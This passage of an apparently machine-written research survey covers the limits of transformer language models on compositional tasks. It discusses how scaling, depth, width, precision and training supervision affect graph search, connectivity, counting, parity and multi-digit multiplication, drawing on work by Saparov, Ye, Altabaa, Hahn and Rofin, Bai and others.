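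In 2022 Cem Anil and colleagues found that pretrained language models fine-tuned on short problems failed on longer ones, whatever their size. The same year, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues reported a similar result in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, which tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into formal queries. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), accuracy on new kinds of sentence stayed flat or fell as the fine-tuned models grew. When the models learned from examples in the prompt, accuracy rose with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better.

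### Learning the parts and learning the whole

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, tested whether a model that has learned every part of a task can combine them. In one of their four tasks, the input is a row of short strings. The model starts at one string and repeatedly jumps to the string whose first two characters match the last two of the current one, writing down the right-hand neighbour of each string it reaches. The sub-tasks include copying a row of strings, copying it in reverse, and following the jumps without writing down the neighbours.

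A 150-million-parameter model built on the LLaMA design learned all the sub-tasks perfectly. For the combined task it needed about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as for all the sub-tasks together. It needed about as many when trained on the combined task alone, which suggests that it did not reuse what it had learned from the sub-tasks. The other three tasks, including multiplying long numbers, also took more examples than their sub-tasks combined.

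Thomm and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model with two extra signals that specified which string its middle layers should find at each step. This model learned the string task from 300,000 examples, while a model five times its size scored 0% with the same number of examples. They did not compare a range of sizes.

### The case that scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Each of their main tasks combines up to three of 16 fixed weight matrices, in a sum with varying coefficients, to form a small network. A second network must learn to imitate the first from a description of the combination. There are 560 ways to pick three matrices from 16, and the test uses combinations withheld from training.

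Larger networks did better on withheld combinations if they had trained on enough others. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 across six ways of describing the combination, including a written instruction and a set of examples. The number of training combinations networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of matrices. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of matrices, but they do not prove that training finds this solution.

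The result depends on which combinations the training data cover. Generalization suffered if any matrix was missing from training, or if a group of matrices appeared only with its own members, which left the network no evidence about how that group combines with the others. Some matrices could appear much more often than the rest without harm, but generalization dropped noticeably when some appeared only rarely. The first version of the paper was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later "can lead" fits these conditions better. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found something similar in image models, where a greater variety of combinations mattered and more data alone did not.

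Some of the negative studies did not meet these conditions. In one of the 12 tasks of Ontañón and colleagues, models learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions, but "jump" appeared in training only on its own. All six model sizes scored 1% or less when the test used "jump" in combinations. This training data breaks the rule about isolated groups, so Redhardt and colleagues' results suggest that models of any size would fail. Thomm and colleagues also presented sub-tasks separately, and their model combined them only after many examples of the whole task. Roy and Saparov's short chains contained very few connected pairs, and accuracy rose when there were more.

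In the search experiments, however, poor coverage can't explain why training on larger graphs usually failed. Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs covered every lookahead evenly, and the supply of examples was practically unlimited. Choosing the training graphs by difficulty might still make the task easier to learn.

Redhardt and colleagues' positive result does not contradict this, because their tasks require no long chain of steps. The matrices are added together, which a network can do in parallel, and the withheld tasks combine no more matrices than the training tasks do. The result covers new combinations at a familiar instance size, while the search and length studies test larger instances. Their main networks also have no attention. They report that transformers needed even less data, but on the same kinds of task.

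### What small models can show about large ones

In their scaling runs, Saparov and colleagues trained transformers with up to 60 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3 8B. Across that range, a 67-fold increase in parameters did not make search on 31-vertex graphs easier to learn. This is good evidence that widening the network is not enough by itself, and it counts against the idea that search improves smoothly with size.

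Experiments that train small transformers on one algorithmic task are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that search might emerge at much greater scale. Allen-Zhu's two-hop results support taking this possibility seriously, because the gain appeared only at 8 billion parameters. A study that stopped at 3 billion would have shown no effect of size.

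Saparov and colleagues argue that their ideal training data give an estimate of the upper bound on a transformer's ability to learn search. This is reasonable for a network of the same size that starts from random weights. A large language model has already learned to follow links, compare names and keep track of lists before it trains on a new task, so it may need far fewer examples. But its training text is much less carefully balanced than their graphs, so it could also do worse than a small network trained on search alone.

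## What limits does the architecture impose whatever the parameter count?

Theorists have proved several limits on what a transformer with a given number of layers can compute. These are limits of expressivity, so better training cannot remove them. A proof can cover every size and every setting of the weights, whereas experiments cover only the sizes someone has trained, and a failed run does not show that no setting would have worked. The proved limits all depend on assumptions about the network, usually about its precision or width, and some also depend on unproved conjectures.

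### Why depth sets the number of rounds

Attention moves information between positions once per layer, so a network with 32 layers has 32 rounds of communication per pass. Extra width lets each round carry more information but does not add rounds.

A network can do many steps in one round. To add 30 numbers, it can add them in pairs, which leaves 15 sums, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, so it needs five rounds instead of 29 additions in sequence. The architecture limits a task if no fixed number of rounds is enough for every instance size.

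In 2024 Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky studied these limits by comparing transformers with a standard model of computer clusters. In that model, the input is spread over many machines, each with far too little memory to hold all of it. In each round, every machine can do any computation on its own data and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. As Altabaa and colleagues explain, such a cluster can imitate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. So if the number of rounds a task needs keeps growing with the task's size, a transformer of fixed depth must eventually fail at it.

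### The class TC0

Circuit theory describes the same limit differently. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of tasks that circuits can solve at every *n* while their depth stays fixed and their size grows no faster than some power of *n*. The circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a set level.

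William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that circuits of this kind can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. An attention layer computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions at a fixed depth. A few levels of gates can therefore replace each layer, however long the input is. So for any task outside TC0, every fixed-depth transformer fails at some input length *n*.

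However, TC0 includes parity, majority (deciding whether more than half of a string's bits are ones) and adding a long list of numbers. It also includes the sum of K products, so the TC0 result cannot explain why all seven models that Patil and colleagues tested failed at K = 30.

### What the impossibility claims assume

Nobody has proved the best-known claim of this type, that no transformer of fixed depth can decide graph connectivity at every size. It would follow if TC0 were smaller than NC1, the class of tasks solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls this separation widely believed but unproven. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits as a central open problem.

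AI systems have since proved many results in this field, so the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 may not stay open for long. The titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results up to 7 October, do not include a separation of the two classes. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture, but did not mention TC0. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would make the claim about connectivity unconditional, but would not by itself show how large a graph must be before a given network fails on it.

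Sanford and colleagues claim that the depth a transformer needs to follow a chain of *k* links must grow with the logarithm of *k*. Their claim depends on a different conjecture, that as rings of links get longer, a computing cluster needs more rounds to tell one ring from two rings of half its length.

The results also depend on numerical precision. The TC0 result usually lets the number of bits in each value grow with the logarithm of the input length, to about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. If the precision is fixed, as it is in deployed models, transformers can compute only functions in the smaller class AC0, whose circuits have no threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity and majority are outside AC0, so this limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

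When a network is deep, the limit from fixed precision matters only for enormous inputs. Johan Håstad proved that a circuit of depth *D* without threshold gates needs roughly 2 to the power n^(1/(D−1)) gates to compute the parity of *n* bits, ignoring constant factors. A circuit of depth 3 would need about a trillion gates at n = 1,600. At depth 33, a trillion gates would be enough until *n* had 52 digits. A transformer layer corresponds to several levels of gates, so a network with dozens of layers would be even deeper than that.

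Some theories place transformers in AC0 by assuming that each attention head attends to exactly one position, which implies that transformers cannot compute majority. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 32 bits, and these networks still solved majority at 256 bits. An impossibility proof for a simplified network may therefore not apply to real transformers, which can average over many positions.

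The other main assumption concerns width. If width could grow with the input, attention could collect the whole input at one position, and a large enough feed-forward block could compute the answer there, so depth would impose no limit. Theorems about depth therefore restrict either the width or the computation at each position.

### An exact limit for graph connectivity

Ye and colleagues avoid the unproved conjectures by analysing a restricted network. It has attention layers but no feed-forward blocks, and its attention weights are not scaled to sum to one. Each layer appends its output to the vector, which doubles the vector's length. They prove that L layers can handle a diameter of 3^L, and that this is the maximum when the weights are not negative.

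The reach triples because attention uses the stored information three times, in the query, the key and the value. Suppose the vector for every vertex lists all the vertices within *m* links of it. The network compares the query from vertex *u* with the key from vertex *w*, and the score is positive if their lists share a vertex, which happens when *u* and *w* are at most 2*m* links apart. The network then adds *w*'s list to *u*'s. That list extends another *m* links beyond *w*, so *u*'s new list covers everything within 3*m* links.

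The network starts with a matrix A that has a 1 wherever two vertices are linked or identical. An entry of the power A^m is positive exactly when a path of at most m links joins the two vertices. Each layer multiplies three copies of its stored matrix, which turns A^m into A^(3m).

| Layers | Longest distance the network can decide | Distance that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
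| 3 | 27 | 28 |
| 4 | 81 | 82 |

In a line of eleven vertices, v0 to v10, the two ends are 10 steps apart, which is too far for two layers to connect. At the start, the list for v0 contains v0 and v1. After the first layer, it runs from v0 to v3, the list for v6 runs from v3 to v9, and the list for v7 runs from v4 to v10. The lists for v0 and v6 share v3, so the second layer adds the list for v6 to the list for v0. The lists for v0 and v7 share no vertex, so v10 is not added, and the list for v0 ends at v9. The network wrongly reports that v0 and v10 are not connected, an error that a third layer would fix.

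Other weights might make a two-layer network give the right answer for v0 and v10. Ye and colleagues show that any such network must also, on some graph, give a positive score to two vertices with no path between them. Because the weights are never negative, no later layer can cancel this false score. One can then build a graph, containing both the false connection and a path of length 10, that the network gets wrong. The two-layer proof applies to graphs of 23 or more vertices.

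Trained networks matched the prediction. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer version on random graphs with 24 vertices and a three-layer version on graphs with 64. On new graphs, the two-layer network was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 links apart, and the three-layer network for pairs up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable for pairs further apart. The trained weights could be negative, a case the proof does not cover, so the limit seems to hold somewhat more widely than the proof does. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 links. Training does not always produce a network that reaches the limit set by its depth, and much depends on the choice of training graphs.

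The design also requires each vector to be wide enough to list all the vertices. Using this method, Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, could list at most about 4,000 vertices. Eight layers can span any connected graph of that size, since 3^8 is 6,561, so the model's other 24 layers would add nothing. Only more width would let it handle larger graphs. A more compact way of storing the lists could change these figures.

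### How much reach each extra layer adds

Every position in Ye and colleagues' network can attend to the whole graph, but a position in a language model can attend only to earlier text. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of facts under this restriction. The prompt lists facts as pairs, such as (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d), in any order, and ends with a starting item. The model must name the item a given number of steps along the chain from there.

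In one theoretical model of a transformer, the first layer joins the two items of each fact. In every later layer, a position can collect the items stored at any earlier position that shares an item with it. Under these rules, a wide enough network can follow 2^(L−1) − 1 steps in L layers whatever the order of the facts, and up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 if the order is favourable. With three layers, that is three steps in any order and four in a favourable one.

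The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer networks separately on each number of steps and tested them on pairs not used in training. Accuracy was nearly 100% on three steps, 46.1% on four and 25.1% on five. A two-layer network, which should manage one step, scored 100% on one step and 8.4% on two.

On four-step chains, accuracy depended on the order of the facts. Take the chain a→b→c→d→e, starting from *a*. In the second layer, the final position collects the fact (a, b). In the same layer, the position of (c, d) can collect (b, c) and (d, e) only if both came earlier in the prompt. That position then stores everything from *b* to *e*, so in the third layer the final position can match *b* and obtain *e*. Accuracy was about 90% when (c, d) came last of these three facts and about 20% otherwise. One order in three qualifies, which implies an overall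 accuracy of about 43%, close to the measured figure.

The 25% score on five steps is harder to interpret. According to the theory, the answer cannot reach the final position, but the network did much better than random guessing among the items in the prompt. It may have done so by ruling out items it had found at other distances.

Width also mattered. On three steps, the three-layer network scored 12% with a width of 128, 72% with 256 and 99.6% with 512. A four-layer network with a width of 128 quickly approached 100%. The extra layer lets it follow the chain one step at a time, so it does not need to store several partial chains at once. By a rough count that excludes token embeddings, the four-layer network has about a fifth as many parameters as the three-layer one of width 512.

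In other results, too, reach grows exponentially with depth. Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer of constant width that follows *k* links in about log₂ k + 2 layers, so 11 layers are enough for 1,000 links. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve graph connectivity with depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of vertices. The path-merging procedure that Saparov and colleagues found in trained networks also doubles its reach with each layer.

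*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves theorems about depth-first search, and a computer has checked the proofs. The model writes out its search one vertex at a time, choosing the next vertex in each pass. This is hard for a single layer because the prompt lists the two ends of each link as separate tokens. To find where a link from vertex *q* leads, the network must locate *q* in the list and then read the token that follows it. But before any attention, the vector for that following token contains no information about *q*.

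A one-layer network must therefore send a summary of the whole list to the final position. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's capacity as heads × width × precision, the number of bits it can deliver to one position. On graphs with *N* vertices and many links, one layer needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as N². With two layers, a capacity proportional to N log N is enough, because the first layer copies each token's predecessor into its vector and the second can then look up *q* directly. Ma and Sojoudi note that this reduces the width needed, but not the number of parameters or the running time.

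More layers let the network look ahead before it chooses. With *k* ≥ 3 layers, the design checks whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps through each unvisited neighbour. This result covers only one design, so it does not rule out a longer look-ahead in other networks of the same depth.

| Layers | Steps along a chain, any order | Steps along a chain, best order | Look-ahead in graph search |
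|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 6 | 31 | 121 | 9 |
| 8 | 127 | 1,093 | 33 |

A longer look-ahead does not guarantee a shorter search. If the goal is beyond the look-ahead distance in every direction, the model uses ordinary depth-first search and may explore many dead ends. The look-ahead design also lets every position attend to the whole prompt, which standard language models do not allow.

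### Counting and the size of the vocabulary

The limit on counting tokens depends on a transformer's width. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a transformer can count exactly how often tokens occur in a text if its width is at least the size of the vocabulary, the set of different tokens that can appear. They also prove that the task becomes much harder once the vocabulary is larger than the width.

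Attention can count by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in the text. If every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, the average's component along a token's direction gives that token's share of the text. Multiplying by the length of the text gives the count. But a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles. If the vocabulary is larger than *d*, some directions must overlap, so occurrences of one token change the count of another. For example, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so 64 occurrences of the wrong token could change a count by one.

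A network can in principle correct for this leakage, but Yehudai and colleagues show that the weights it would need grow as a power of the problem's size, which makes the procedure numerically unstable and practically impossible to learn. When they trained transformers from scratch, performance dropped sharply where the vocabulary exceeded the width. The transformers also failed badly on larger vocabularies or longer texts than those they were trained on. Leading pretrained models failed in similar ways.

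By this measure, every Llama 3 model is on the difficult side of the threshold, because the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is about eight times the width of even the 405-billion-parameter model. A prompt that uses only a few different tokens may be easier than this comparison suggests. Gong also found interference between items in pretrained models on the N-back memory task.

### What the theorems imply for deployed models

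In these results, the failure threshold depends on depth or width, so the effect of extra parameters depends on where a developer adds them. In Ye and colleagues' network, doubling the number of layers squares the reach, so going from two layers to four raises it from 9 to 81. In the counting result, the threshold equals the width, so doubling the vocabulary a network can count takes about four times the parameters. This corresponds to β = 0.5 in the formula of Laber and colleagues. Adding experts to the existing layers would raise neither threshold, so β would be zero.

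The theorems therefore support claim (a) from the first section, that every model of fixed size fails at some *n*, but only for some tasks and under stated assumptions. They don't support the claim that larger models fail at the same *n* as smaller ones. If too little depth were the reason Llama 3 8B fails on a task like connectivity, the 405-billion-parameter model, which has about four times as many layers, should do far better.

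None of these limits predicts the collapse between 20 and 30 parallel values that Patil and colleagues reported for the sum of K products. A network can compute all the products in one layer and then add them in pairs. Even 60 products need only six rounds of addition, and the smallest model they tested has 32 layers. The counting theorem concerns width, but it does not set a number of items that every network can hold.

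Models with dozens of layers follow far fewer steps in one pass than the architecture's limits allow. Under Tian and colleagues' rules, a wide enough network with 32 layers could follow more than two billion. Yet Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter transformers, which also had 32 layers, did only modestly better than chance on two hops. Even if those models needed 27 layers to read the sentences and produce the answer, the remaining five should be enough for 15 steps.

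Altabaa and colleagues found a similar gap across many tasks. They tested five pretrained language models on 17 kinds of problem, with written reasoning switched off. Fifteen of these are inside TC0, including parity, majority, adding two binary numbers and retrieving an item from a list. At n = 128, the models solved only two of the 17, checking whether a string contains a certain symbol and checking whether a graph contains a certain link. They failed the other 13 problems inside TC0, as well as the two believed to be outside it, which are deciding whether a path exists in a graph with one-way links and in one with two-way links. The TC0 limit could explain only those last two failures.

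The small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained from scratch did somewhat better, solving 8 of 19 tasks. They had four layers, enough for a chain of three lookups by Tian and colleagues' rules, but learned to do only one. Their width of 256 may have been too small for several lookups in parallel, although Tian and colleagues' four-layer network managed three steps with half that width. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and training data, but it suggests that something other than the number of layers stopped the networks from making a second lookup.

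## When is the limit in the training rather than the architecture?

Networks with enough layers for several lookups often learn to do only one, and theorems about depth do not explain why. Researchers can check whether training is the cause by changing only the network's training data or supervision (the targets it is trained to produce) and repeating the test. If the network now succeeds, its architecture was not the limit, because weights that solve the task exist and training can find them.

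If a change of data makes no difference, the limit may still be in the training, because other data might work. The comparison is also fair only if the retrained network takes the same test under the same conditions. A network that is now allowed to write out its steps gets many passes instead of the one it had before, so its success does not show what a single pass can do.

The test can also give a mixed result. An architecture may allow a solution but make it very hard for training to find. Better supervision would then fix the failure, but so might a different architecture.

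### Seven theories against trained networks

In October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues compared what seven theories predict about transformers with what transformers learn. For each theory, they worked out which of 19 tasks should be easy and which should be hard, and proved new results where the literature had gaps. Three of the theories appeared in the previous section: circuits without threshold gates (AC0), circuits with them (TC0), and clusters of machines that exchange data in rounds.

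Three more theories concern expressivity. The star-free theory describes networks in which each attention head picks out exactly one position. Such networks can track the order of events but cannot count in cycles, as parity requires. C-RASP is a programming language whose programs translate into transformers and can move information only by counting how many earlier positions meet some condition. In BAPO, the later part of a text can use only a short summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of tokens retrieved from it. The seventh theory, based on sensitivity, is the only one about learnability.

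For the main comparison, Altabaa and colleagues used the small four-layer networks from the previous section (roughly three million parameters). They varied the instance size from 8 to 256 and the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536, with five random starts for each combination. A task counted as easy if any run passed the 90% level at the largest size. The table shows how often each theory's predictions matched the results.

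| Theory | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| Cluster of machines | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity (nine tasks only) | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Of the 40 "hard" predictions, 34 held, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of this difference arises because the networks failed 11 of the 19 tasks, so calling every task hard would have been right 58% of the time. The rest of the difference arises because "easy" predictions are usually based on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, or only on the lack of a proof that the task is impossible, and neither shows that training will find a solution.

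Theories based on star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP correctly predict that the small transformers would fail at parity, but they wrongly attribute the failure to an inability to express it. The transformers failed even on their own training examples. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 examples, their training accuracy was between 50% and 59%. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, and a network with three million parameters has ample room to store the answer for each, so the obstacle must lie in training.

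Several other failures also suggest that the limit is in the training. When the networks added two binary numbers, accuracy varied widely between random starts and improved with more data. They failed to learn to check whether a graph contains a given link when training scored one final answer per graph, but succeeded when it scored an answer for every link. They could retrieve two or three items from a list and check whether all or any of them were ones only up to sizes between 16 and 64, but seemed to need only more data. They did not learn to find the parity of the retrieved bits at all.

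Altabaa and colleagues also tested length generalization, training on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 configurations of each network, combining three model sizes with nine position encodings. For a single lookup, 5 of the 27 configurations succeeded at every input size. For checking brackets of one kind with no limit on nesting depth, only a medium-sized configuration with no position encoding did, and only in one of its five random starts. Indexing worked with a fixed wave pattern for each position, and lookups worked with encodings of the distance between tokens. No encoding was best for every task, so length generalization depended on a design choice that has little to do with parameter count.

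The clearest case against an architectural limit comes from majority and retrieving an item by its position in a list, two of the tasks that the five pretrained language models failed at 128 items without written reasoning. The four-layer networks learned both tasks at every size up to 256. Language models use the same basic architecture with far more layers and parameters, so neither their architecture nor a lack of parameters explains these failures. (GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at 128 when it could reason in writing.)

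The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since a language model must infer the task from a written description and three examples, and its tokens may not line up with the items in the list. But both differences come from how developers build and train the models, and adding parameters would not change them.

### Why parity is hard to find

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) works out in full the first section's argument that parity's sensitivity makes it hard to learn. The paper uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of length *n*. Parity's average sensitivity is *n*, while majority's grows only as the square root of *n* and is about eight for strings of 101 bits. A task that depends only on the first bit has an average sensitivity of one.

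Attention makes high sensitivity hard to achieve because it averages its inputs. If a position attends evenly to *n* bits, flipping one changes the average by about 1/n, and the network has to amplify this tiny change into a different answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies small differences.

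Hahn and Rofin prove that the two sources of amplification together must satisfy

C · E[B²] ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n

where C depends on the size of the weights, B is the total magnification from layer normalization, s is the average sensitivity and H is the number of attention heads. For parity, s = n, so the right-hand side grows roughly as √(n/log n). With natural logarithms, that is about 5 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For majority it does not grow at all. A network that computes parity must therefore amplify more and more as strings get longer, while one that computes majority need not.

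Strong amplification makes the network fragile. If the amplification comes from dividing by a number close to zero, a slight change in the weights moves that number away from zero, and the amplification is lost. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long enough strings, even a tiny random change to the weights leaves a network unable to compute parity. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, the average squared change in the output approaches 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, based on whether nearby settings do better. Here almost no nearby setting does well, so training has little to guide it.

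More parameters do not remove this problem. The theorem applies to any fixed network whose width is more than 12 times its depth, and extra width makes the result slightly stronger. Llama 3 8B easily meets this condition, but the proof covers only networks in which every position can attend to the whole string, and Llama's positions can attend only to earlier text.

Trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each task and length, and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. This effect rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely rose for majority and two other low-sensitivity tasks. During training on 25-bit parity, the network became fragile at the same moment its error suddenly dropped. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching,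 and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), later work found that less sensitive functions also tend to have more stable solutions in tasks with other kinds of output.

The theory concerns very long strings, so it doesn't predict the length at which training should start to fail. It also describes the solutions, not how training reaches them. It doesn't explain why Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed at eight bits, since Hahn and Rofin's learned 25-bit parity in at least some runs. Nor does it explain the failures at adding binary numbers or combining retrieved items, because those tasks have low sensitivity.

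A transformer that fails to learn a task under one kind of supervision can learn it under another, at least at moderate lengths. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on parity in two ways. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned 10-bit strings from 364 examples but never learned 20- or 30-bit strings. When also trained on the parity so far at every bit, the same network learned 20-bit strings from 644 examples and 30-bit strings from about 1,200.

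The network still read the string once and wrote no steps to refer back to, so this change meets the criterion above, and the architecture was not the limit at 30 bits. The extra targets probably help because the early ones depend on only one, two or three bits, which gives training an easy starting point.

### A shortcut that fits the training graphs

Networks that fail at parity often cannot fit their training examples, but on graph connectivity, they can fit them almost perfectly and still learn the wrong procedure. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, where each possible link was present with probability 0.08. On nearly every new graph of this kind, the networks correctly judged whether each pair of vertices was connected. When the graph was two separate chains of ten vertices, they almost never got every pair right.

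The longest distance in those chains is nine links, exactly the two-layer limit from the 3^L bound. The networks also failed on two separate cliques, groups in which every vertex is one link from every other, so distance does not explain the failures.

The networks had learned a shortcut based on counting links. In a random graph, vertices with many links usually belong to the same large connected group, so guessing that two such vertices are connected is usually right. In a graph made of two separate cliques of ten vertices, every vertex has nine links, so the same rule wrongly predicts that vertices in different cliques are connected.

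Ye and colleagues explain the choice between the shortcut and the algorithm by splitting the weights of their simplified transformer into two parts. If relabelling the vertices makes no difference to how a layer works, its weight matrix has the form

W = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and A and B are small matrices that training adjusts. The I part carries out the path-finding algorithm from the previous section, in which two vertices interact only if their lists share a vertex. The J part compares every entry of one list with every entry of the other, which amounts to multiplying the two vertices' link counts.

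In a one-layer network, the algorithm and the shortcut (the J part) both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, because both help with easy pairs. After that, the outcome depended on the training graphs. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut, because it wrongly joins vertices that have no path between them. Connected graphs with a diameter beyond the network's reach strengthen it, because the algorithm wrongly outputs "no" for their most distant pairs and only the shortcut outputs the correct "yes". If such graphs are common enough, the shortcut survives.

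When Ye and colleagues trained the same standard two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, leaving out those with diameters too large for it to handle, it succeeded on the two chains and did better on the two cliques. The network's size and design had not changed, so the earlier failure came from the data. A small share of the larger-diameter graphs in the training data did no harm.

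Adding layers while keeping the original data did not help, and all the deeper networks also failed on the chains and cliques. This is surprising if the only problem was training on graphs beyond the network's reach. Three layers can cover 27 links, and a graph with 20 vertices has a diameter of at most 19, so every training graph is within a three-layer network's reach.

Experiments with a one-layer network, which can handle distances of up to three links, suggest that training data has to include problems at the limit of what the network can do. When its training graphs had diameters of up to two, the network learned the algorithm for those distances but failed on longer ones. With diameters of up to four, it struggled to learn the algorithm at all. It did best when the maximum was three. The limit rises as the network gets deeper, so a developer who adds layers but trains on the same easy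 graphs may gain nothing.

### Multiplication

Multiplying long numbers became a standard example of transformers' limits after *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. For two four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy was 4%, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

Dziri and colleagues then tried to fix the failure with more training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems that multiplied numbers of up to four digits by numbers of up to two. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on fully written-out long multiplication gave the same pattern. To see whether the model would eventually learn to solve larger problems, they continued training far past the point where accuracy levelled off,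 spending about $50,000 on the version without written steps and $40,000 on the version with them. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits. They gave each digit its own token in case GPT-3's way of splitting numbers had caused its errors. The training set covered most of the roughly 100 million such products, but the model still could not reliably multiply two three-digit numbers. From results like these, they concluded that transformers may have inherent limits on tasks that combine many steps.

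Their analysis of partial answers gives a better clue to the cause. They calculated how much knowing a pair of input digits reduces the uncertainty about each digit of the product. The last digits of the two numbers fully determine the last digit of the product, and the first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. For the product's second and second-to-last digits, the best pair removes only about 10%. A network can therefore get the first and last digits of the answer mostly right by matching pairs of input digits, but this helps little with the digits between them.

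In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) followed these middle digits through training. The digits are hard because each one depends on its own column's products and on a carry that depends on every column to its right. In 12 × 34, for example, the ones digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which gives 4, so the answer is 408. A four-by-four multiplication has 16 single-digit products. The ones digit of the answer needs one of them, the thousands digit needs 10, and the millions digit needs all 16.

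Researchers trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 problems that each multiplied two four-digit numbers, with the digits written from right to left. It learned the first two digits of the answer and the last almost immediately, and the third eventually, but it never learned the four in between. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. When the researchers changed an early digit of the input, the model's scores for the middle digits of the answer did not change as they should have. Training had settled on a partial solution that lacked the necessary long-range connections between digits.

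The same design learned the task when its supervision changed. In implicit chain of thought, the training examples at first include the written partial products and running sums. After each round of training, Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer were left. The finished network got every test problem right without writing any steps. Attention heads in its first layer each picked out a pair of digits and stored their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer then gathered the stored products needed for each digit of the answer.

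A simpler change to the training worked almost as well. To find each digit of the answer, the network needs only the sum of the products in that digit's column and the incoming carry. The digit is the remainder after dividing this sum by ten, and the next carry is the quotient. Bai and colleagues added a training target that rewarded two attention heads in the second layer for representing the sum. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy, with no written steps at any stage. Since two layers are enough with this training, the 1% score under ordinary training does not reflect a limit of the architecture.

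More parameters did not replace that guidance. A network with 12 layers and eight heads also scored about 1% under ordinary training, and it failed on the same middle digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help, but they also mention a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% after fine-tuning in 2023. That model presumably differed in its data and earlier training too, so its size may not explain the higher score. Bai and colleagues' comparison shows that size is not enough with 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of the 81 million four-by-four problems, but it does not show what a very large network would do with many more.

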